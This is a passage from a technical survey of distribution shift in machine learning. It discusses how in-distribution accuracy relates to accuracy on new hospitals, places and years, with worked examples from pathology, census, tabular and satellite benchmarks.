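| Animals at a new camera trap (Terra Incognita) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 |

The result for the sketches is close to negative. Only a very small subset showed a reversal, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a selection of that size may be mostly noise. Even with thousands of models, then, the search can fail to find a large subset that shows a reversal.

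The results for hospital 5 are less secure than the table suggests. The correlation on the 60,000 chosen patches was −0.62, but the rank correlation, which uses only the models' order, was +0.28. A few models with extreme scores probably produced the negative figure. Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. That holds for the X-rays, where the rank correlation on 50,000 images was −0.87, but not for hospital 5.

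Over all patches, the ordinary correlation was 0.99 at hospital 4 and 0.80 at hospital 5. These correlations seem to conflict with the scatter that Miller and colleagues found, but the two groups used different models and different sets of patches. The rank correlation over all of hospital 5 was only 0.48, so ID accuracy only weakly predicted how the models ranked there too.

Identifying what the chosen images have in common is harder. X-rays with the label "pleural other", which covers certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. The proportions by sex and race also differed. The share of X-rays without any abnormality hardly changed, at 39% and 38%, so label shift is not the explanation. These differences show that the subset is not a random sample, but they don't reveal which feature caused the models' errors. The tissue patches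 come with too little information for even this comparison.

Models that had not trained on the ID data did not show the reversal. When Salaudeen and colleagues applied general image-text models without further training, correlations on the chosen subsets were strongly positive, including 0.94 for X-rays. This fits the view that the reversed models had learned misleading features from the ID data. Both test sets may be equally unfamiliar to the image-text models, or both may have been in their web training data, so the result doesn't prove that these models are robust.

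A hospital that wants the best average result on the MIMIC-CXR images can still use higher ID accuracy as a guide to choosing a model. But the chosen subset shows that this choice can leave many patients with a less accurate model, as in the group-level failures described in a later section. Searching for such a subset requires labels for the new hospital's images, so it can reveal the problem only after those labels are available.

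### Agreement between models as a warning sign

A hospital usually has new images long before it has labels for them. It can still estimate models' accuracy from how often pairs of them agree, which requires no labels, if agreement and accuracy follow the same line between the original data and the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Agreement-on-the-Line* on more than 20 shifts with hundreds of neural networks. Agreement rates scattered wherever accuracies did, so they can also be used to detect when no line exists.

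| Test set | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205 on the probit scale. A network with 93.0% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.48, so the line predicts 0.857 × 1.48 − 0.205 = 1.06, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 85.5%. The VGG network with that ID accuracy scored 84.9% when Recht and colleagues tested it.

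The same calculation for Camelyon17 predicts 76% OOD accuracy for every network with 95% ID accuracy, but their actual OOD accuracy ranges from about 50% to 95%. The low R² for agreement, which can be calculated without labels from the new hospital, is a warning not to trust this prediction. In the stain example, a network that uses stain and one that uses shape would agree on most patches at the training hospitals but on only about half at the new one. Two networks that both use shape would still agree at the new hospital, so pairs with similar ID agreement would differ widely in OOD agreement.

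A refined method uses each network's own agreement with the others. For networks h and h′, with Φ⁻¹ the probit scale and a the slope of the agreement line, it assumes

½[Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of h) + Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of h′)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of h) + Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of h′)] − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)}

Every term on the right side of the equation can be measured without OOD labels. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three networks give three equations for their three unknown OOD accuracies. With more networks, the method finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations. On Camelyon17, its estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the simple line. On ImageNet-V2, where a line exists, the average error was 2.1 points.

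The link between agreement and accuracy has been observed but not fully explained. Older types of model can have a clear agreement line whose slope differs from that of their accuracy line, so the method is safe only for neural networks. Networks can also agree because they share a mistake. If they had all learned to rely on surgical ink, they might keep agreeing while missing the same cancers. The check also covers all images together, so it can't reveal subsets where the relation between accuracies is reversed. At hospital 4 in the OODSelect experiments, accuracies over all patches lay very close to a line, but the relation was negative on a subset of 35,000 patches.

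### Two hospitals with large shifts and different outcomes

Monitoring systems often compare new images with old ones directly. Guan and Zhou tested whether such comparisons reveal a loss of performance. They used PathGen-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts, and did not train it further. The model had not been trained on Camelyon17, so the three hospitals that supplied the training data in earlier experiments served only as a reference for normal performance, and the other two supplied the test data.

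For each test hospital, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches and measured how much the images differed from the reference images, as a multiple of the ordinary variation among reference batches. Performance is given as AUC, the probability that a random tumour patch receives a higher tumour score than a random normal patch, so 0.5 is chance level.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image shift, two common distance measures | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
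| Image shift, Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Images from hospitals 4 and 5 both differed greatly from the reference, and by one measure the shift was twice as large at hospital 5. But the model became much worse only at hospital 4. Distance measures reflect every change in appearance, including changes in features the model does not use. The classical bound on accuracy is loose for the same reason.

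Hospital 5 supplied 85,054 patches, the same number as the new hospital in Miller and colleagues' tests, so the two sets are almost certainly the same. Networks trained on Camelyon17 had accuracies anywhere between chance and 95% on these patches, whereas PathGen-CLIP's AUC did not fall. The harm from a shift therefore depends on the model as well as the images. The comparison is not exact, because AUC measures only how well the scores separate tumour from normal patches, so accuracy can fall while AUC stays the same if all the scores move up or down together.

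The confidence index in the table also requires no labels. If the model gives a patch a tumour probability of p, the index is the average of 2 · |p − 0.5| across patches. A patch with p = 0.9 contributes 0.8, and one with p = 0.47 contributes 0.06. The index fell in every batch from hospital 4 and rose in every batch from hospital 5, in line with performance.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the 20 batches from a hospital share its scanner and stains and so amount to one test. Earlier results for confidence were worse. For the Camelyon17 networks that Baek and colleagues examined, accuracy estimates based on average confidence were off by an average of 13.3 points, more than twice the error of the refined agreement method. If a model's confidence falls at a new hospital, that is a good reason to have some images labelled, but steady confidence is weak evidence that the model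 still works.

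## Census and traffic data from another place

People with the same age, education and occupation can have very different chances of a high income in different places, whereas tumour tissue is still tumour tissue at another hospital. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained a classifier on the census records of 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was about 81% in California and 10.3 percentage points lower in Puerto Rico. They estimate that 89% of that drop came from a Y|X-shift, a change in how likely a person with a given record is to have a high income.

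### What the table leaves out

The California model used nine facts about each person. Income also depends on things that the table doesn't record, such as local wages and the languages a person speaks. If C is a variable of this kind, then

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y | X, C = c) · P(C = c | X)

P(Y|X) can then change even if P(Y | X, C) is the same everywhere, as with the unrecorded groups in the first section. Suppose that 80% of managers who speak fluent English earn more than $50,000, compared with 40% of other managers. If 95% of managers in California are fluent, 78% of managers there earn more than $50,000. If 20% of managers in Puerto Rico are fluent, 48% of managers there do. A model given only a person's occupation should then predict that a manager earns more than $50,000 in California but not in Puerto Rico.

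Photographs are different because people usually label them by looking at them. Whatever they used to recognize a dog is in the pixels, so P(Y|X) can't change much unless labellers make many mistakes or follow different rules. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why strong Y|X-shifts are common in tables but rarer in images and text.

### Relative regret

A model's accuracy can drop in a new place even when no better model is possible there. Suppose 90% of people with a certain record earn more than $50,000 in California and 60% do in Puerto Rico. A high income is the best guess in both places, but its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. If the share in Puerto Rico were 30%, the opposite guess would be better there, with an accuracy of 70% instead of 30%.

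Relative regret captures this difference. On the target distribution Q, it compares the error of the model f_P, which was trained on the source P, with the lowest error that any model of the same class can reach.

relative regret = error_Q(f_P) / min_f error_Q(f) − 1

In the example, it is zero when the share is 60% and 133% (0.7/0.3 − 1) when the share is 30%. A positive value doesn't prove a Y|X-shift, because a model can also do badly on a target whose inputs were rare in training.

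Liu and colleagues studied five tasks that researchers often use to compare demographic groups. They trained on the largest group and tested on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. Relative regret was low, so they built WhyShift, a collection of census and traffic data with shifts between places and years. They chose its main examples to include large changes in P(Y|X).

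### Splitting a drop into three parts

Liu and colleagues estimated how much of a drop comes from a Y|X-shift using DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition"), a method by Cai and colleagues. R_P(x) is the model's error rate on people with record x in the source, and R_Q(x) is its error rate on people with the same record in the target. The model makes the same prediction for both groups, so any difference between R_P(x) and R_Q(x) comes from a change in P(Y|X). But the two rates can be compared only for records that occur in both places.

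DISDE therefore compares the two error rates on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to records that are common in both places:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p and q are the frequencies of record x in the source and the target. If either is zero, so is s. Writing E_S for an average over the shared distribution, the rise in error splits into three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

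The averages over S cancel, so the three brackets always add up to the total. In the first bracket, only the mix of records changes, from the source mix to the shared mix. In the second, only P(Y|X) changes. In the third, the mix changes again, from the shared mix to the target mix.

Nobody can collect data from S directly, but a classifier can supply the weights that turn real samples into it. Cai and colleagues train this domain classifier to tell which place a record comes from. If the two samples are equally large, its ideal output is the probability

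π(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

that the record comes from the target. Since s(x)/p(x) is proportional to π(x), each source example gets the weight π(x). By the same reasoning, each target example gets the weight 1 − π(x). Records that clearly belong to one place therefore count for little. With samples of unequal size, the weights need a correction for the proportions.

In this invented example, the source contains only groups A and B, and half of the target belongs to a new group, C.

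| Mix of people | Error rates | A | B | C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 75% of people, 10% error | 25%, 30% error | none | 15% |
| Shared | Source | 60%, 10% error | 40%, 30% error | none | 18% |
| Shared | Target | 60%, 20% error | 40%, 40% error | none | 28% |
| Target | Target | 25%, 20% error | 25%, 40% error | 50%, 50% error | 40% |

The classifier outputs 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B. Weighting the source by these values gives a ratio of 0.75 × 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.5, or 60% A and 40% B, which is the shared mix. Error rises by 25 points, of which 3 are because group B is harder and more common in the shared mix than in the source, 10 are because of the Y|X-shift, and 12 are mainly because of the new group.

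### From West Virginia to Maryland

Cai and colleagues applied the method to a model that uses census data to predict whether a person has a job. They trained it on data from West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, and tested it on data from Maryland, where its accuracy was 61%.

| Part of the drop | Points | What a large value would mean | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mix of familiar people | 0.78 | Maryland has more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia | Retrain on the West Virginia data with more weight on such people |
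| Y|X-shift | 6.29 | People with the same record have jobs at different rates in the two states | Add a missing variable, or label enough Maryland data to train a new model |
| People rare or absent in training | 1.35 | Maryland has kinds of people that the West Virginia data hardly cover | Survey those people and retrain |

The standard errors are between 0.7 and 1 point, so only the Y|X-shift is far from zero. It makes up about three quarters of the drop. Cai and colleagues knew the cause because they had deliberately left education out of the data. Marylanders are better educated on average, and education affects employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

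They tested the other two remedies by changing the ages in the training data. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population, and DISDE attributed almost all of the 17-point drop to people absent from training. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In another test, the training data included all ages but too many young people. Reweighting these data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

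DISDE's breakdown is only a rough guide to the right remedy. In the test with too many young people, it attributed 5.2 points to people rare in training and 2.0 to a harder mix of familiar people. A developer who acted on the larger part would have paid for new data, although reweighting the old data was enough. Cai and colleagues call the boundary between the two parts somewhat arbitrary.

The size of each part also depends on how a model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary network for satellite images with one trained by a method called DANN, which makes the network's internal features similar in the source and target data. For the ordinary network, changes in the mix of features accounted for all of a 7.4-point drop. With DANN, they accounted for only 1.7 points, but a changed relation between features and labels accounted for another 5.3, so the total drop barely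 shrank, to 7.0 points.

DISDE needs labelled examples from the target, though fewer than training a new model would. It cannot compare two places that have no records in common. It splits only average errors, so it does not apply directly to worst-group accuracy.

### When the line disappears

Liu and colleagues tested 22 training methods, each with 200 settings, on seven shifts. The table gives the R² of a straight line fitted to all of these models. It also gives the drop and the share due to Y|X-shift for the best version of XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

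| Prediction | Shift | Drop in points | Share due to Y|X-shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
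| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017, New York | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

R² is much higher in the two settings with little or no Y|X-shift. Liu and colleagues created the last setting by reversing an 80/20 mix of people below and above 25. Performance drops more there than in Puerto Rico, so a pure X-shift can hurt performance as much as a Y|X-shift even when source accuracy is still a useful guide for choosing a model.

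The share of Y|X-shift doesn't determine R² exactly. It is 100% for taxi rides and 60% for accidents, yet the taxi models' accuracies fit a line far better. A Y|X-shift can even keep every model on a straight line. If a random 12% of labels reverse, a model with accuracy a scores 0.88a + 0.12(1 − a) = 0.76a + 0.12. The ranking changes only if the labels change for inputs on which the models disagree. Each share in the table also describes only one model, while R² is calculated over thousands.

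The six natural settings cover 169 source-target pairs, because each source has several possible targets. In 87.2% of the pairs with drops of more than eight points, over half of the drop was attributed to Y|X-shift. But 163 of the 169 pairs have California, Mississippi or Nebraska as their source, so the percentage might differ with other sources. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, revised August 2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues expanded the collection to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, and Y|X-shifts were still the most common type.

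### Finding the missing variable

Liu and colleagues also looked for the people who accounted for the performance drop in Puerto Rico. They trained one model on California and another on Puerto Rico, weighting both samples to the shared distribution. They then used a small decision tree to describe where the two models disagreed most. Its rules picked out college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

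These jobs require good communication, and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. The drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and accuracy in Puerto Rico improved for all 22 methods. The same variable made no significant difference when they applied the California models to South Dakota. Adding a variable can therefore help with one shift but not another, even when the training data and prediction task are the same.

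This search requires labels from Puerto Rico and some knowledge of the place. Liu and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis. The large improvement is still good evidence that a missing variable caused most of the drop.

### Why TableShift found a line

TableShift, Gardner and colleagues' collection of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, seems to contradict WhyShift. Across all tasks and 19 methods, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.81. The drop in accuracy for the best ordinary tree-based model on each task ranged from 1.25 points, when predicting income in another US region, to 34.49 points, when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly.

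But a correlation across tasks can be useless for choosing a model for any one task. In this invented example, each task has two models.

| Task | Model 1, ID | Model 1, OOD | Model 2, ID | Model 2, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 70% | 65% | 72% | 63% |
| Medium | 80% | 76% | 82% | 74% |
| Easy | 90% | 85% | 92% | 83% |

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy over all six models is 0.97, but on every task, the model with higher ID accuracy has lower OOD accuracy. The pooled correlation is high because easy tasks tend to remain easy after a shift. It helps predict whether a task with high ID accuracy is likely to have high OOD accuracy too. A developer choosing an income model for Puerto Rico needs to compare models within that one shift, as Liu and colleagues did.

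A study of newer models shows the same difference. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine networks pretrained on large collections of tables. These networks take a new task's labelled training rows and the rows to predict as input, and need no further training. The study covers three TableShift tasks: voting in the South, lead in children's blood, and repayment of home equity loans. Loza and colleagues conclude that models with higher ID scores tend to have higher OOD scores. But on the loan task, two versions of a model called TabICL had the highest OOD scores with only moderate ID scores.

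Loza and colleagues also compare pretraining on real tables with pretraining on artificial ones, but this comparison is unreliable because they count Google's TabFM as pretrained on real data and then describe its training data as artificial.

### Label frequencies

In TableShift, the change in label frequencies between source and target correlated strongly with the drop in accuracy, at about 0.7. The four tasks with the largest changes were the outliers from the pooled trend. ID accuracy and the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy.

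A label shift can lower accuracy in the same way as the changed mix of bulk and personal mail in the first section, with the two labels in place of the two groups. Let t be the model's accuracy on positive examples and n its accuracy on negative ones. In a pure label shift that takes the share of positive labels from b to b′, accuracy changes by

(b′ − b) · (t − n)

Suppose a model is right about 95% of borrowers who repay and 50% of those who don't. Its accuracy is 86% if 80% of borrowers repay, but 68% if only 40% do. Many models do better on the more common label because this raises their accuracy on the training source. They then lose accuracy when that label becomes rarer.

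The loan task is a likely example. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy fell 22.6 points with their best tree-based model. Loza and colleagues measured AUC, which fell by at most 0.06 on any of the three tasks. AUC reflects only how well the scores separate the two labels, so a pure label shift would leave it unchanged. The two groups tested different models, but the contrast suggests that the models could still rank borrowers almost as well as before but put too many of them on the wrong side of the cut-off.

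This makes TableShift and WhyShift easier to reconcile, because a label shift also changes P(Y|X) and DISDE would count at least part of its effect as Y|X-shift. However, the evidence from TableShift is limited, since all models on a task share the same change in label frequencies and the 99% is therefore based on only 15 different values. Gardner and colleagues also found no clear relation between the drop and their direct measure of change in P(Y|X). That measure describes how much P(Y|X) changed, whereas DISDE estimates how much the change affected a particular model. A large change may do little harm if the most likely label for each record stays the same.

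### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, prepares a model for shifts that nobody has observed yet. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the training distribution P. DRO considers every distribution Q′ within some distance r of P and minimizes the error on the worst of them:

min over f of [ max over Q′ with d(Q′, P) ≤ r of error_Q′(f) ]

The distributions within this distance form the ambiguity set. A developer must choose the distance measure d and the radius r. In group DRO, a variant for data with known groups, the ambiguity set contains only mixtures of those groups.

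On tabular data, DRO has not reliably beaten ordinary training. In WhyShift, DRO models were competitive on some shifts and worse than other models on the rest, and their results varied greatly with their configuration. Methods for unbalanced data and for fairness did about as well as the plain XGBoost models they started from. Tree-based methods had good target accuracy in six of the seven settings, but their accuracy dropped as much from source to target as that of other methods, so they probably did well because they fitted the source better. On TableShift, no method consistently beat ordinary tree-based models, and methods designed for label shift often lowered both ID and OOD accuracy.

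Wang and colleagues examined why DRO fails and found that the type of model and the way of choosing its settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius. Namkoong writes in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* that modellers often choose the ambiguity set for mathematical convenience, and that its worst case does not resemble any real target state. When the researchers trained tree-based models on such a worst case, accuracy improved in the worst of 50 target states but fell considerably overall. DRO can therefore be useful to someone who cares most about the worst outcome, but they may have to accept much lower overall accuracy.

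Pretraining on many tables has not removed the problem either. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, tested a leading pretrained model on data from WhyShift and TableShift. They recommend it for small datasets with balanced labels and an X-shift, but found that it lost much of its performance under Y|X-shifts. Tree-based models remained the best general choice. Three newer versions of TabPFN, among the nine models that Loza and colleagues tested a year later, also lost performance after a shift.

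### A little data from the target

A small amount of labelled target data can help more than a different training method. When Liu and colleagues chose each model's settings using California data, it mattered little whether they selected for average accuracy, accuracy on the worst group or small differences between groups. When they chose the settings using labelled data from Puerto Rico, target accuracy rose substantially for both DRO and tree-based models, even though the models had still trained only on Californians. Some of the models already worked better in Puerto Rico, but the researchers could not identify them from the California data.

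Labelled target data can also go into the training set. Liu and colleagues added data on 250 Puerto Ricans to the California data when training five common methods. Choosing these people from the groups with the largest Y|X-shift improved accuracy more than choosing them at random. But finding those groups already requires labelled target data. Liu and colleagues also warn that collecting more data on particular groups may raise privacy concerns for marginalized people.

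### Estimating accuracy before the labels arrive

Labels can take weeks or months to arrive. A music streaming service, for example, learns only later which subscribers have left. Until then, it can estimate its model's accuracy from old labelled data and new unlabelled data, but it has to assume something about the cause of the shift. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* how inaccurate these estimates can be if the assumption is wrong.

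They distinguish a change in the population from a change in how a company's software records it. If subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them are likely to leave. Recorded activity can also fall because the software fails to match some subscribers with their listening history and records zero activity for people who listen every day, but those people are no more likely to leave than before.

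Importance weighting assumes that the population changed and that P(Y|X) stayed the same. It gives old examples more weight if their records have become more common, then measures the model's accuracy on the weighted examples. Optimal transport assumes that only the recorded values changed. It matches new records to old ones with as little total movement as possible and carries over the old labels. Leest and colleagues tested both methods on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses people who leave or flags people who stay.

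| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption held, and otherwise did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. After the recording fault, importance weighting treated active listeners with a false zero like people who had stopped listening, so it overestimated how many would leave. The fault had created a Y|X-shift in the recorded data, although the true relation between listening and leaving had not changed.

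Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes in the old labelled data. They first introduce the known recording faults, then reweight the examples using only variables that the faults didn't affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered data to estimate its accuracy under the new conditions. They tested this on 12 TableShift datasets with different population mixes and artificially missing values. The estimates were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting, 5.8 for optimal transport and 3.4 for assuming no change.

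The same procedure can show which fault is worth fixing. In one week of a simulated case at the streaming service, the software failed to find many subscribers' profiles, but fixing this would have helped little. Correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped most.

In these tests, Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers would identify all of them. With four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate as more faults went unnoticed. The method also misses population changes that don't appear in the unaffected variables. In the eighth week of the streaming case, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show it.

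## Satellite images and text from later years

Data from the same place can shift over time, and how much accuracy a model loses as a result depends on the task. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) found that a language model could lose 40 points over five years when naming a politician's party from a tweet, but only about one point when predicting the rating in a restaurant review.

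### What time changes

New things and words appear, such as a new kind of building or the word "Brexiteers". These amount to a domain shift, since nothing like them occurred in training. If a fixed share r of the remaining old material gives way to new material each year, accuracy after t years is

accuracy(t) = a_new + (a_old − a_new) · (1 − r)^t

where a_old and a_new are the model's accuracies on old and new material. It falls quickly at first and then levels off, because less and less old material is left to replace.

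Familiar things also become more or less common, which is an X-shift or a label shift. Accuracy then changes with their proportions, so it can fall steadily, rise, or go up and down with the seasons.

The correct label for an input can also change, which is a Y|X-shift. For example, the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes overnight, so accuracy on that question drops all at once. Many such drops on different dates together look like a smooth decline.

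In this invented example, a model is 90% accurate on data from its training period.

| What changes | Type | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the remaining old subjects give way each year to new ones, on which the model scores 50% | Domain shift | 86.0% | 73.6% | 63.9% |
| A hard group (45% accuracy, against 95% for the rest) grows from 10% of the data by four points a year | X-shift | 88.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
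| In the third year, the labels of a random fifth of the inputs reverse | Y\|X-shift | 90.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

Real data usually combine these changes, so the shape of the curve alone does not identify the cause. In the census data from New York, for example, a Y|X-shift explained only 13% of the drop between 2010 and 2017. The way people collect data changes too. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that the mix of subjects in three large collections of web text changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three, extended its coverage to many more sites.

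### Satellite images after 2013

In FMoW-WILDS, a model classifies satellite images into 62 categories of building or land use, such as recreational facility. Koh and colleagues trained a network on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. They tested it on images of other locations, both from the same years and from 2016 to 2018.

| Region | 2002–2013 | 2016–2018 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
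| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | 5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | 10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | 36.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | 6.7 |

Accuracy in Africa fell by more than half, but average accuracy fell by only 6.7 points because Africa supplies a small part of the test images, roughly a tenth judging by the scores in the table. Koh and colleagues report that worst-region accuracy fell by 26.0 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%. That figure compares different regions, since the worst region was Europe or Asia in the earlier period and Africa in the later one. Africa had one of the two highest accuracies on the older images, so a regional breakdown of the ID results would not have shown that it was at risk.

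Accuracy fell further in later years. On images from 2017, the last year in the test set, average accuracy was 48.1%, 11.6 points below the ID figure. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, but Koh and colleagues saw a gradual decline, with no sharp drop that would suggest the sensor was the cause.

To check whether the later images were simply harder, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, keeping the total number the same. Accuracy on the later test images rose from 53.0% to 57.4% on average and from 32.3% to 48.6% in the worst region. Most of the loss therefore came from the age of the training data. The remaining gap in the worst region was 8.3 points, between 56.9% on the older images and 48.6% on the later ones. Koh and colleagues give this gap as 16.3 points, which is the size of the improvement.

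It is less clear why accuracy fell so much in Africa. The region's mix of land uses differs greatly from other regions', with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities, and Koh and colleagues suggest label shift as a partial cause. But the network classified older African images well, so this difference could explain the drop only if it grew after 2013. A shortage of training images can't explain the drop by itself either, because Oceania had even fewer and kept the highest accuracy. Three training methods designed for domain shift, including group DRO, did no better than ordinary training on average or in the worst region.

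Despite the regional loss, ID accuracy was a good guide to which model would do best. Miller and colleagues scored 162 models on this dataset by their accuracy in their worst region, and found a close linear relationship between that score and ID accuracy (R² = 0.984). A developer who picks the most accurate model on old images will therefore usually have one of the better models for later images, though it can still be wrong about most of those from Africa.

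### Wild-Time

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models for six tasks on data from earlier years, then tested them on held-out examples from the same years and on examples from later years. The last column of the table gives the score on the later examples for a model trained on data from all years. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for deaths in hospital, where they are AUC multiplied by 100.

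| Prediction | Training years | Later years | Drop in points | Later years, trained on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 94.6 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 | 91.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 57.2 |
| News category, from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 78.1 |
| Research field, from a paper's title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 52.1 |
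| Land use, from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 | 57.8 |

The abstract of *Wild-Time* reports an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the scores on the training years. The drop was smallest on the satellite images, at 4.0 points. FMoW-WILDS uses images from the same source but has a drop of 6.7 points, probably because its training period ends in 2013 instead of 2015.

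The results for hospital readmission do not show that old training data caused the drop. On the later patients, a model trained on all years scored 57.2%, while the model trained only on earlier patients scored 61.3%. Later patients may be harder to predict. Yao and colleagues describe the benefit of training on all years as large on every task, which is wrong for this one.

Accuracy need not fall steadily over time. On yearbook photos from 1930 to 2013, models trained on photos from before 1970 did better on the early 1990s than on the early to mid-1980s. This fits an X-shift in which hairstyles and clothes come and go. The titles of research papers include a Y|X-shift. Papers about attacks on neural networks used to appear mostly under computer security and later moved towards machine learning, so the best guess at the category of a similar title changed.

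Yao and colleagues selected six tasks on which accuracy fell substantially and gradually, so these tasks are a poor guide to how much accuracy a typical model loses. They left out two others. In the first, models predicted the level of precipitation from 122 weather measurements and one categorical variable. A model trained on seven months of data scored 46.1% on the following four months, and one trained on all months scored 47.6%, so the shift over time lowered the score by at most about 1.5 points. In the second, models predicted how strongly a drug binds to its target. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.36 for a model trained on earlier years and 0.72 for one trained on all years. Yao and colleagues excluded this task because the fall came suddenly, in 2017.

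None of the other training methods tested was consistently better than ordinary training. Training on one period at a time, oldest first, raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to about 44%.

### Text tasks that age at different speeds

Luu and colleagues compared eight text tasks using GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. For each task, they kept the test set fixed and changed only the period the labelled training examples came from, so differences in test set difficulty cannot affect the comparison.

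They summarized each task by a temporal degradation score. Let S(t′→t) be the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t. They calculated

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] · sign(t′ − t)

and fitted a straight line to D against the training period. Suppose that models trained on 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020 score 70, 80, 90, 80 and 70 on a test set from 2018. D is then −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the slope is 10 points a year. Without the change of sign, losses on either side of the test year would cancel out and the slope would be zero.

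| Task | Points lost per year of distance |
|---|---|
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Summary of a news article | 1.38 |
| Angle from which an article presents an issue | 0.98 |
| Whether a name in a tweet is a person, place or organization | 0.96 |
| Rating given in a restaurant review | 0.26 |

The news figures are less exact than the others because Luu and colleagues grouped those articles into two-year periods, which affects the score. But the differences between tasks are far too large for that to matter. Two of the tasks use tweets, and performance falls eight times as fast on one as on the other, so the speed at which language changes cannot determine the loss by itself. It also matters whether the words that change are the ones that indicate the label, and the words people use to praise a restaurant, for example, stay much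 the same from year to year.

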